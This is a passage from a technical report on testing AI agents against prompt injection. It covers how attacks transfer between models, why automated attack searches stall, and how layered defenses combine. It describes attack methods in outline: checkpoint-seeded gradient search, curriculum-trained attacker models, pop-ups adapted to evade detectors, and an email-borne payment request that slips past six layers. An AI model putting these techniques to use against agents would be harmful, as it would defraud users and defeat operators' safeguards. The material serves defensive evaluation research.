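How hard a test a replayed attack provides depends largely on which system the attacker developed it against. The best evidence comes from Dziemian and colleagues, who ran a public contest to attack 13 models, then replayed successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that had broken the most robust model often worked on the others, but attacks that had broken weak models hardly ever worked on the most robust one. Replaying attacks from weaker models therefore tends to overstate a stronger model's robustness.

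### Replaying the contest's attacks

The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through screenshots. The organizers asked companies that filter inputs by default to switch the filters off, so the results measure how well attacks carry over between models without a separate detector. One of the 13 models, Meta SecAlign 70B, was defended against prompt injection.

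After the contest, the organizers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which gave a pool of 2,679. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and on two others, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first. Four models that can't process images received only 2,449 of the attacks.

The results form a table with a row for each source, the model that an attack had broken in the contest, and a column for each target, the model that received it in the replay. Each cell gives the share of the source's attacks that succeeded on the target. Where source and target are the same, the cell shows how often an attack worked a second time. These are some of the main results:

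| Source | Attacks in the pool | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | At least 12% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model in both the contest and the replay. Alibaba's open model Qwen3 VL was the easiest target in the replay.

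*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on an earlier contest, found that attacks on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried over best. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks work on other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that in 2026 attacks transferred from more robust to less robust models, "but not the other way around". That is slightly too strong, since attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on the more robust Opus at least 12% of the time.

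### How far selection explains the pattern

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks able to overcome strong safety training exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, whereas attacks on vulnerable models often use simpler strategies. But the table would be lopsided in the same direction even if attacks differed only in strength. If each model had a threshold and an attack succeeded whenever its strength exceeded that threshold, the few attacks that cleared the highest threshold would clear all the others, while most attacks that cleared a low threshold would fail at a high one. The real results are less orderly, since the attacks that broke Opus failed on other models 19% to 56% of the time.

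The scenarios also differ between rows. Participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the main results, and those were probably easier for attackers in general. Suppose attacks on a weak model succeed 80% of the time in easy scenarios and 30% in hard ones. Attacks taken only from easy scenarios will then succeed 80% of the time, while equally well-made attacks spread evenly over both kinds will succeed 55% of the time. This could account for some of the high rates in the Opus row.

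It explains much less of the 0% in the other direction. Each scenario has at most nine attacks, so Qwen's 276 attacks came from at least 31 of the 41 scenarios. If they were spread evenly, nearly 90 would have come from the 13 scenarios in which people broke Opus. Because the 0% is rounded, at most one of the 276 attacks could have succeeded.

The figures in the Opus row are imprecise because they come from only 44 attacks. For a target that received all of them, 44% means about 19 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 58%. Even this range is too narrow, because attacks from the same scenario or the same person tend to succeed or fail together, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The gap between the Opus and Qwen rows is much too large for chance to explain, but chance could explain small differences within the Opus row.

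Participants could also see an attack work on one model and adapt it for another. The table labels each attack by the model it broke, which may not be the model its author developed it on. Someone might have developed an idea on Qwen and refined it until it also broke Opus. The replay would then count its success on Qwen as transfer from Opus. The organizers removed exact duplicates only within the same model and scenario, so near-copies remain in different rows. One participant contributed 63 very similar attacks across 21 scenarios and 9 models. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that such reuse may have inflated their transfer rates.

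Many attacks failed when the organizers reran them on the source model, where they had first succeeded. But luck explains little of the success against Opus. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it, and 0.5% succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, only about one in 200 of the successful attacks would have worked again. At least half did, so the successful attacks were on average far better than the failed ones.

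One failed run doesn't show that a target resists an attack, since the attack might work half the time. Four runs of such an attack would include at least one success about 94% of the time. The rates in the rest of the table therefore understate how many of the attacks can work on a target at least occasionally.

### Why the replay gave higher figures than the contest

In the contest, 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 45% in the replay. The figure for Opus rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. The rates rose without the models becoming weaker, because the contest counted every attempt, including failed drafts, while the replay used only attacks that had already worked on at least one model. For example, if 50 of 1,000 texts succeed against a model, the rate is 5%. If a tester then replays only those 50 and 25 work again, the rate for the same model is 50%.

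The mix of attacks in the pool also affects each target's total. The seven more vulnerable contest models supplied 70% of the pool and Opus less than 2%, because people had broken the weaker models in more scenarios. As a result, most of the pool consists of the kind of attack that carries over poorly to a robust model.

The totals also include attacks first used against the target itself, which matters most for Opus. A rate of 2.5% corresponds to about 67 successes, and at least 22 of those must come from the 44 attacks that had already broken Opus. Without those 44 attacks, the success rate on Opus falls to between 1% and 2%. People who attacked Opus directly broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The denominators differ, but a tester who saw only the attacks replayed from other models would probably not have guessed that more than a third of the scenarios were vulnerable. No other model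 in the contest was more robust than Opus, so testers could not replay attacks from a more robust model.

Gemini 3 Pro has the opposite advantage, because nobody in the contest had attacked it. Attacks in the replay succeeded 16% of the time against it and 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 344 of them were in the pool because they had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing those 344 would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate to between 37% and 44%, so Gemini 3 Pro did resist the replayed attacks better. The replay doesn't measure how well it would resist attacks developed for it, and tests of Gemini 2.5 by Shi and colleagues showed that this can differ.

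The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports different figures for the same model, from a benchmark of very strong attacks by Gray Swan, the company that hosted the contest. The attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

### TRAP and the arithmetic of overlap

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, reported a similar asymmetry. Their benchmark gives a web agent one of 18 ordinary tasks on copies of six popular websites, such as a shop and an email service. They combined each task with 35 injection templates and ran the resulting 630 cases on six models. An injection succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link to the attacker's site.

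Of the injections that worked on GPT-5, 88.8% also worked on DeepSeek-R1, but only 26.0% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5. Korgul and colleagues conclude that injections that work on more robust models transfer better, and that an attacker could develop injections on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

The two percentages describe the same 71 injections. Let A be the set of injections that worked on one model and B the set that worked on another. Because every injection ran on every model,

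transfer from A to B = |A ∩ B| / |A|, and transfer from B to A = |A ∩ B| / |B|.

GPT-5 followed 80 injections and DeepSeek-R1 followed 273, with 71 in common. DeepSeek-R1 therefore followed 88.8% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 (71/80), while GPT-5 followed 26.0% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 (71/273). The ratio between these percentages depends only on the two totals, whatever the size of the overlap, so the asymmetry shows only that GPT-5 followed fewer injections.

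The same arithmetic explains an odd result for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta:

| Source | Ordinary tasks completed | Injections that worked | Average transfer to the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 80 | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 104 | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 128 | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 171 | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 192 | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 273 | 39.1% |

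Average transfer falls steadily as the number of successful injections rises. Llama 4 Maverick comes second, but it completed only 22% of ordinary tasks, so it may have followed few injections partly because it was a poor agent. A tester who chose source models for their low attack success rates might pick a model like this and mistake its poor ability as an agent for resistance to injection.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both failed on 71 of the same injections, about twice the 35 or so expected if their failures were unrelated. Some of the excess comes from how the benchmark presented the injections. Buttons worked much better than links and accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures and 191 of DeepSeek-R1's 273. If half the tasks used buttons, this alone would raise the expected overlap to about 47. The remaining excess suggests that the models share weaknesses to particular tasks or wordings.

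TRAP also differs from the contest in using injections built from fixed templates, which Korgul and colleagues didn't revise for any of the six models. Their table therefore shows how much the models' failures overlap, while the contest's table includes the effects of people working on a particular model.

### Strings optimized on a small open model

Gradient-based attacks carried over much less well. In June 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reported a transfer test of GCG. The researchers optimized injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and replayed them on seven larger ones. They used 20 AgentDojo cases and kept only injections that had worked at least some of the time on the source. Some injections had been optimized for a single case, and others for many cases at once. The table gives ASR in percent:

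| Target | Optimized for one case | Optimized for many cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2 | Below 2 |

A Qwen model about 60 times the size of the source still followed more than a fifth of the injections, but the injections lost most of their effect on models outside the Qwen family. Differences in training and design between families therefore seem to matter more than size, though the study used only one source model. The injections optimized for a single case did better on the source but worse on every Qwen target, so the attacks that score highest on the source aren't necessarily the ones that carry over best.

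Replaying these strings would have given a misleading picture of GPT-5's robustness. In the same study, the researchers ran the TAP search directly against GPT-5. Its average ASR was only 4.7%, but at least one of four separate searches found a successful injection in 30% of the 80 cases. The two tests differ in search method as well as source, and the transfer test didn't include TAP's readable injections, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from the strings themselves.

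The texts that TAP found provide some support for Dziemian and colleagues' explanation. Crude claims of authority often worked against Qwen3-4B on the first attempt. These claims mostly failed against GPT-5, and the injections that succeeded looked like ordinary content related to the user's task. This suggests that the attacks that work on the two models differ in kind as well as strength, although it rests on the researchers' reading of examples.

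Readable attacks have also carried over from small models in other settings. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied direct injection, in which the attacker types into the application. Texts developed with a small substitute model succeeded on average 49.6% of the time against five models. But two of the five also served as substitutes, and four came from the same two model families. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that jailbreaks developed on one open model succeeded at high rates on closed frontier models. Jailbreaks may carry over more easily than injections because they don't have to make an agent call the right tool with the right details.

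### Pages adapted to the same defense

In most replays from earlier tests of defenses, the attacker had developed the attack against the same model without the defense. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) instead kept the defense and changed the model. The researchers built web pages with pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices but led to an attacker's page or download. An automated attacker revised each page for up to ten rounds, using feedback from a defended agent running on Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers then replayed the pages on agents with the same defense running on Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B.

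They tested two kinds of agent. One sees only screenshots, and the other also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. Averaged over the defenses, the attacks succeeded in these percentages of runs:

| Agent's model | Screenshots and page elements | Screenshots only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (source) | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 84.1 | 92.2 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.7 | 83.9 |

These figures cover only pages that had worked on Qwen in at least two of three runs. Depending on the defense, 133 to 180 of the 180 pages qualified. With the SnapGuard detector, 140 pages qualified for the screenshot-only agent and succeeded in 81.9% of runs on Muse. If the 40 excluded pages had all failed on Muse, the rate would have been about 64%.

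The high rates are also weaker evidence of evading defenses than they appear to be. The same pages succeeded about as often on Gemma and Muse with no defense. The original pages, before any adaptation, had already succeeded in about 90% of runs on the undefended Qwen agents, and several defenses had almost no effect on those pages. Much of the transfer therefore shows only that the same pop-ups work on all three models.

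SnapGuard is a more useful case because it stopped most of the original pages. On the Qwen agent that also sees page elements, it cut the attack success rate from 89.3% to 15.9%, and adapting the pages then raised the rate to 80.6%. On the corresponding Gemma agent, the adapted pages that qualified succeeded in 91.3% of runs both with and without SnapGuard. SnapGuard examines the screenshot, so a page adapted to pass it on one agent will usually pass it on another, and only the pop-up's effect on the model has to carry over.

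A defense that depends on how the model responds to it may keep more of its effect on a new model. In-Context Defense adds examples of cautious reasoning to the agent's prompt. On the screenshot-only Muse agent, attack pages adapted to this defense succeeded in 82.7% of runs, compared with 97.7% for the same pages without the defense. The new model responded to the examples differently enough to retain some protection.

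An attack developed against the same defense can thus be a demanding test even on a new model. But all three models in this study are small by the standards of late 2026, and the contest's results suggest that attacks developed on such models will transfer less well to the most robust ones.

### What a test report must say about its attacks

Companies now describe new models with benchmarks of collected attacks. According to TechFeed, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with 1,130 broadly applicable attacks in 28 scenarios and reported an ASR of 2.0% with 15 attempts. The benchmark replaced one on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know several things about the attacks:

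- **Source:** The report should name the model and version on which the attacker developed each attack, and say whether the tested defense was switched on. If the attacker moved between models, the model that finally gave in is not enough.
- **Selection:** It should say whether the set contains all attempts or only successes, and how many attacks came from each source and scenario. Results for each source should appear separately, with the target's own attacks left out of the transfer figure.
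- **Reliability:** It should give the number of runs per attack and the success rate when the tester reruns the attacks on their source. If they no longer work there, a low rate on the target is not evidence of robustness.
- **Reuse:** It should distinguish replayed texts from new ones, for instance where a tester reuses a trained attacker model, as in *Climbing the Hill* (2026), to write fresh injections for the target.
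- **Exposure:** It should say whether the developer had seen the attacks, or close variants, before training the model or building the defense.

The contest's organizers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open models, to support work on robustness. Those companies may have trained later models on these attacks, and replaying the attacks on such a model would partly test what it had already learned.

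The public part of the collection has a different bias. It consists of 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen but failed on every closed model in the replay. Because the organizers selected the attacks for those failures, running them again on one of the same closed models should give a success rate close to zero.

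## When the search for an attack fails, 2025 to 2026

An adaptive test can also produce a low attack success rate (ASR) on a vulnerable system, because the search may be too weak to find the attacks that work. Gradient search and trained attacker models have both failed this way, and in most cases better versions of the same searches then broke the same defenses and models.

### Two audits of StruQ and SecAlign

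SecAlign's designers found that the strongest optimized attacks succeeded in only 1% to 8% of cases. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) checked whether such low rates came from a strong defense or from a search that failed to find working attacks. They rebuilt StruQ and SecAlign on three small open models and ran GCG, the usual gradient-based search, on 50 text tasks, again trying to make the model print a fixed word. GCG succeeded in 6% of cases on the Llama-3 model trained with SecAlign, and running the search for more steps barely raised that rate.

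The auditors then gave GCG better starting points by using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. An early checkpoint has learned little of the defense, so an attack on it is easy to find. The auditors started the search on the next checkpoint from that attack, and repeated this process up to the finished model. This version succeeded in up to 100% of cases against StruQ and up to 96% against SecAlign, depending on the model. On 20 other tasks, each with a different injected instruction, it succeeded in 80% of cases against SecAlign on Llama-3, compared with 15% for ordinary GCG with the same number of steps.

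The audit assumed that the attacker had the developer's checkpoints and knew the whole prompt. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an outside attacker wouldn't have the checkpoints, and such an attacker would rarely know the whole prompt either. They therefore tried two attackers with less access. The first had only the published weights of the original and defended models, and used them to approximate the missing checkpoints. It succeeded on 18 of 20 tasks (90%), though with so few tasks the true rate could be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

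The second attacker had no access to the target's internals. The auditors developed one text on their own SecAlign model, using its checkpoints, and replayed it on an 8-billion-parameter SecAlign model that Meta had released separately, where it worked on 63.9% of tasks. Ordinary GCG found nothing that worked on Meta's model, even with the model's weights and 5,000 steps, so the transferred attack exposed a weakness that a direct search had missed. Texts developed on the Mistral and Qwen models never worked on Meta's model. Someone attacking an open model can therefore obtain much of what the auditors assumed, provided a closely related model is available. For a closed model, such an audit mainly shows what the developer could find before release.

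In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker the finished model's weights and the full prompt, which is no more access than the defenses' designers had given theirs, though they call knowledge of the full prompt "often unrealistic". They first examined why GCG does so poorly. At each step, GCG uses gradients to pick a shortlist of replacement tokens, then tries them out. When the researchers filled the shortlist at random and changed nothing else, the search did about as well on average across 50 tasks, so the gradients were giving little guidance. The cause could be gradient masking by the defense or the general difficulty of searching text, and the comparison doesn't show which.

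Their own attack begins by looking for text that draws the model's internal attention toward the injected instruction, then passes the result to GCG. They ran both versions against SecAlign on 40 tasks and varied how much text the search could add. The table gives ASR in percent:

| Added text | Llama-3, GCG | Llama-3, attention first | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, attention first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
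| 20 tokens | 12.5 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 75.0 |
| 25 tokens | 32.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| 30 tokens | 35.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| 35 tokens | 45.0 | 72.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 |

The designers had allowed 20 tokens, but an attacker who writes a whole email has no reason to stop at 20. With 35 tokens, even ordinary GCG succeeded on 45% and 70% of the tasks. Length may not explain the whole increase, because the larger allowances also let the attacker place text in a second position.

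In the first row, ordinary GCG succeeded on 32.5% of tasks against the Mistral model, while the SecAlign paper had reported 1%. Pandya and colleagues found that a single run can succeed or fail depending on the random text it starts from, which may explain some of the difference.

Against StruQ, GCG alone succeeded on 28 of the 40 tasks with Mistral and 23 with Llama-3. The new attack succeeded on 10 of the 12 remaining tasks with Mistral and 8 of the 17 with Llama-3. A tester who ran only GCG would have missed about a quarter of the vulnerable cases.

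### Why trial and error stalls

Gradient search needs the target's weights. For closed models, testers can instead train an attacker model by reinforcement learning. Each injection it writes earns a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task. Attempt i receives the score

A_i = (r_i − average r) / standard deviation of r,

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If every attempt fails, every r equals the average and every score is zero. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The attacker then has no success to learn from.

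*Climbing the Hill*, the September 2026 paper that trained a reusable attacker, calls this the cold-start problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, a group of K attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

With groups of ten, this is about 89% when s is 20%, but only 1% when s is 0.1%. When s is one in a million, only about one group in 100,000 gives the attacker anything to learn from. The attacker's success rate will probably stay at zero throughout training, even though working attacks exist.

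PISmith is designed for attacks that rarely succeed. When successes are rare, it rewards the attacker for more varied writing. It also gives each success extra weight, which can't help when there are none. In the paper, a small open model trained with PISmith directly against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0% against both on the 560 cases of the AgentDyn benchmark, even with ten attempts per case. RL-Hammer, an earlier method that also trains against an undefended model, did no better.

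The researchers next trained the same small model on easier targets, moving it to a harder one only after it had begun to succeed occasionally against that harder target. The training method, the tasks and the attacker's prompt stayed the same. The resulting attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. Excluding the 180 of 560 cases that used training tasks lowers the rates only to about 93% and 39%, so the attacker's success was not limited to the tasks it had trained on.

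Only some easier targets helped. The final rate on Luna was 1.4% with one weak model as the first stage and 87.5% with another. Skipping the intermediate stage left the rate on Terra at 1.6%. A tester who used this apparently thorough method but chose the wrong first target could therefore report that a vulnerable model was almost perfectly robust.

Before starting the Terra stage, the researchers looked for occasional successes. The attacker that had skipped the intermediate stage failed in all 1,800 attempts on the training tasks. The other succeeded in 1.9% of attempts and in 6.1% of cases within ten attempts. Further training raised the ten-attempt rate to 58.3%. *Climbing the Hill* notes that 1,800 failures do not prove that the chance of success is zero. If the attempts were independent, a true rate as high as 0.17% would be compatible with the result. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts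 would have about an 80% chance of producing at least one success. This limit applies only to texts from that attacker.

Without retraining, the attacker whose training ended on Terra succeeded against GPT-6 Luna in 47.3% of cases within ten attempts. Its success rates against five other new targets ranged from 21.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Before any training, the same small model had scored 0% on five of these six targets and 0.2% on the other. Its zeros therefore didn't show that DeepSeek V4 Flash was far more vulnerable to the trained attacker than Gemini 3.6 Flash.

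The attacker's success against GPT-6 Luna also depended heavily on the task. It succeeded in 80.0% of the software-development cases, the kind it had trained on, but in only 15.0% of the shopping cases. These were transferred attacks, because the attacker received no feedback from GPT-6 Luna. They were a demanding test because the attacker had trained against a robust model.

### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 Sol

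OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes an attacker model trained by self-play. The attacker and a varied group of defending models learn at the same time. The attacker gets a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders get one for resisting it and completing their original task. Self-play should reduce the cold-start problem, because the defenders improve alongside the attacker and needn't start out too strong for it.

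OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human red teamers found one in 13%. In the 2025 contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people had done better than the automated search. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side made, so the size of the gap may partly reflect a difference in effort.

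In another test, GPT-Red attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed its attacks on a simulated copy of the agent, then used them on the real one. It reached all three of its goals, which included cutting an item's price to $0.50 and canceling another customer's order. The final attacks were also transferred, but from a copy that closely resembled the target.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. The strongest model in that family, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The test environments were new to the model, but the attacker was the one it had trained against. The low rate is therefore good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but much weaker evidence that the model would resist attackers that use other methods.

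*Climbing the Hill* provides a second measurement of Sol. An attacker whose training had ended on Terra succeeded against Sol in 2.9% of attempts, and in 7.3% of cases within ten attempts. The researchers couldn't afford the queries to train it on Sol. Those rates are low for an attack but high enough to start another stage of training, so an attacker trained on Sol may succeed in far more than 7.3% of cases.

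These results can look contradictory when they appear without their conditions:

| Attacker | Target | Relation between them | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith or RL-Hammer | GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra | Attacker trained on the target | Cases, ten attempts each | 0% |
| Attacker trained on easier targets first | GPT-5.6 Luna | Attacker also trained on the target | Cases, ten attempts each | 93.8% |
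| The same attacker | GPT-5.6 Terra | Attacker also trained on the target | Cases, ten attempts each | 45.0% |
| The same attacker | GPT-6 Luna | No earlier contact | Cases, ten attempts each | 47.3% |
| The same attacker | GPT-5.6 Sol | No earlier contact | Cases, ten attempts each | 7.3% |
| People | GPT-5.1 | Attacked the target directly | Scenarios | 13% |
| GPT-Red | GPT-5.1 | Attacked the target directly | Scenarios | 84% |
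| GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 Sol | Target trained on GPT-Red's injections | Direct injections | 0.05% |

The first two rows cover the same model and cases. Their rates are compatible because each is only a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. Two searches found no successful attacks, but a third found many, so Luna's vulnerability within ten attempts is at least 93.8% on this benchmark.

The two GPT-Red rates involve the same attacker but different target models and different measures of success. GPT-5.1 predates this training. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found an attack, while the 0.05% is its average success rate over all attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would still succeed at least once about 39% of the time.

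An average also depends on the mix of attacks. An early version of GPT-Red found one class of direct injection that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI says only that the success rate for this class is below 10%. Some kinds of attack could therefore succeed much more often than the 0.05% average.

### A failed search as evidence

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, October 2026) reports a search for attacks that found almost nothing. Its defense trains a model to respond to a conversation containing an injection as the original model would without the injection. With Google's Gemma model on AgentDojo, the defense reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of fixed attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%. Utility under attack rose from 64.0% to 80.5%, so the defense did not lower the ASR by stopping the agent from working.

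They also ran PISmith, but for most combinations of model and defense, the attacker's reward stayed at exactly zero. They left these runs out of their results instead of presenting them as 0% ASR under an adaptive attack, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". They claimed robustness only to fixed attacks.

A failed search is some evidence that a defense is robust, since the search would have succeeded against a sufficiently weak one. The evidence is stronger if the same search can break other targets. Dhouib and colleagues obtained no reward for most of their combinations, so their search had shown little ability to break anything in their setup. PISmith's results on GPT-5.6 Luna support their caution, since the same training method went from 0% to 93.8% success once it had a better starting point.

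### Stopping after one round

A search can also fail because it stops too early. In the benchmark that Jain and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, attackers hardly ever succeeded in the first of their 15 rounds. Against Claude Opus 4.6, for example, they succeeded in none of 315 contests in the first round, but in 25 within 15 rounds. The success rate was still rising when the contests ended. Jain and colleagues had chosen the limit to save computation, so a more patient attacker would probably succeed more often.

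The evidence that the attackers learned comes from a separate comparison of attackers that could and couldn't see their earlier attempts. The increase between the first and last rounds doesn't show learning by itself. If every round had the same chance of success, 25 successes in 315 contests would correspond to a chance of about 0.55% per round, and the first round would produce fewer than two successes on average and none about 18% of the time.

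The choice of attack scenario matters as much as the length of the search. In one scenario, the target had to protect a secret, and attackers broke Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3. In another, attackers invented an authority for their instructions and succeeded 26 times against Gemini, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Opus. A tester who tried only the second scenario would have found no weakness in Opus.

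The choice of attacker model also limits the search. Jain and colleagues point out that language models sometimes refuse to write an attack, so a low attack success rate can partly reflect the attacker model's safety training. For this reason, they recommend human red teaming as a complement.

They also report that three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but in three times as many contests. Against Opus, the best attacker found 15 successful inputs in 105 contests, and all three found 25 in 315. At its original rate, the best attacker would have found about 45 in 315 contests. The result therefore doesn't show that a mixture of attackers finds more than the best attacker would in the same number of contests.

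The number of distinct inputs also doesn't show that the attackers had different ideas, because the benchmark counts two inputs as distinct whenever their texts differ. For each target, this number equals the number of contests won, so no successful text occurred twice. The count would be just as high if every attacker had reworded the same trick.

### Thousands of attacks and few ideas

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) investigated that problem. Developers often use an automated attacker to collect successful injections, then train the agent to resist them. Collecting more successful injections should presumably produce a better defense. The researchers ran two attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks with Qwen3-4B as the target. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39%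 and produced 4,282.

They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and did the same with Llama-3.1-8B, for which the collections were smaller and closer in size (1,783 and 1,671 texts). They used two training methods. One rewards the agent for completing the user's task without following the injection, and the other has it imitate recorded correct actions. They then attacked every trained agent in three new ways, using one fixed attack and two adaptive searches. In these searches, a second model scores how close each failed attempt came, so they can make progress before their first success. The table gives the number of cases, out of 40 from AgentDojo, in which the most successful of the three attacks worked:

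| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's texts | Trained on PISmith's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection led to the weaker defense in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large. The others are one or two cases, and with only 40 cases, even the first difference, 19 against 11, could be partly chance. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the 40 cases were again ones in which simple attacks had already worked on an undefended Qwen3-4B, which raises all the rates. Still, the results show that collecting more successful attacks does not guarantee a better defense.

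He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to repetition. Once an attacker model finds a trick that works, it gets more reward by applying the trick to new tasks than by looking for another. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers had noticed that their attacker could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

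To look beyond the wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent. They reduced the descriptions to a list of recurring strategies, and a grading model judged how well the list explained attacks that neither RL-Hammer nor PISmith had produced. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after the early part of training.

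A growing collection can't lose ideas it already contains, so the falling score must come from how it is measured. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies crowd out rarer ones when the list is drawn up. The scores also depend on a language model's judgment and on one family of unseen attacks. They are reasonable evidence that both attackers stopped early on finding new strategies, but they don't establish that repetition caused PISmith's larger collection to produce the weaker defense.

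PIPETTE gives the attacker an extra reward when a successful injection uses a strategy missing from the current list. Its collections reached scores of about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama. Agents trained with the full system, which also changes how the agent learns, had an ASR between 0% and 10%, depending on the model, under adaptive attacks on the same 40 AgentDojo cases. Qwen3-4B's completion rate on ordinary tasks also rose slightly, from 61.86% to 64.95%. These are strong results for searches of about 250 attempts per case. But even zero successes in 40 cases would be compatible with a true rate of about 7% for the same searches, and a better search could find more successful attacks.

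## Several defenses at once, 2017 to 2026

Companies that sell agents seldom rely on a single defense, so an attack that beats a detector in the laboratory may still fail against the product. But testers can overrate the combined defenses if they multiply each layer's low failure rate against old attacks. The result is a poor guide to how often an attack written to pass every layer would succeed.

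Suppose an agent reads an email with a planted request to pay money into a new account. Six kinds of protection may come into play:

| Layer | What it does | How the payment can still go through |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Teaches the model to ignore instructions in the email | The request looks like part of the user's task |
| Input detector | Scans the email before the model reads it | The wording resembles ordinary business mail |
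| Check on actions | Compares the payment with the user's request or with fixed rules | The user had asked the agent to pay this supplier |
| Output filter | Blocks responses that contain listed secrets | A payment contains no listed secret |
| Limited permissions | Caps the amount or removes access to payments | The amount is below the cap |
| User confirmation | Asks the user to approve the payment | The user doesn't check the account number |

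The output filter does nothing against this attack, so an agent with six layers has at most five that matter here.

### The arithmetic of layers

If an agent discards any text that either of two detectors flags, an attack must pass both to get through. When each detector misses 10 of the same 100 known attacks, between zero and ten attacks get through, depending on how many both detectors miss. If the misses are independent, the expected number is one, because an attack passes both with probability 0.1 × 0.1. In general, when the detectors miss a and b of n attacks, the number that pass both lies between max(0, a + b − n) and min(a, b). A tester can't determine the exact number from the two totals alone, but can find it by running both detectors on the same texts. Detectors trained on the same public datasets probably share more misses than chance would produce.

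For a longer stack, let F₁ be the event that layer 1 fails to stop an attack, F₂ the same for layer 2, and so on. Then

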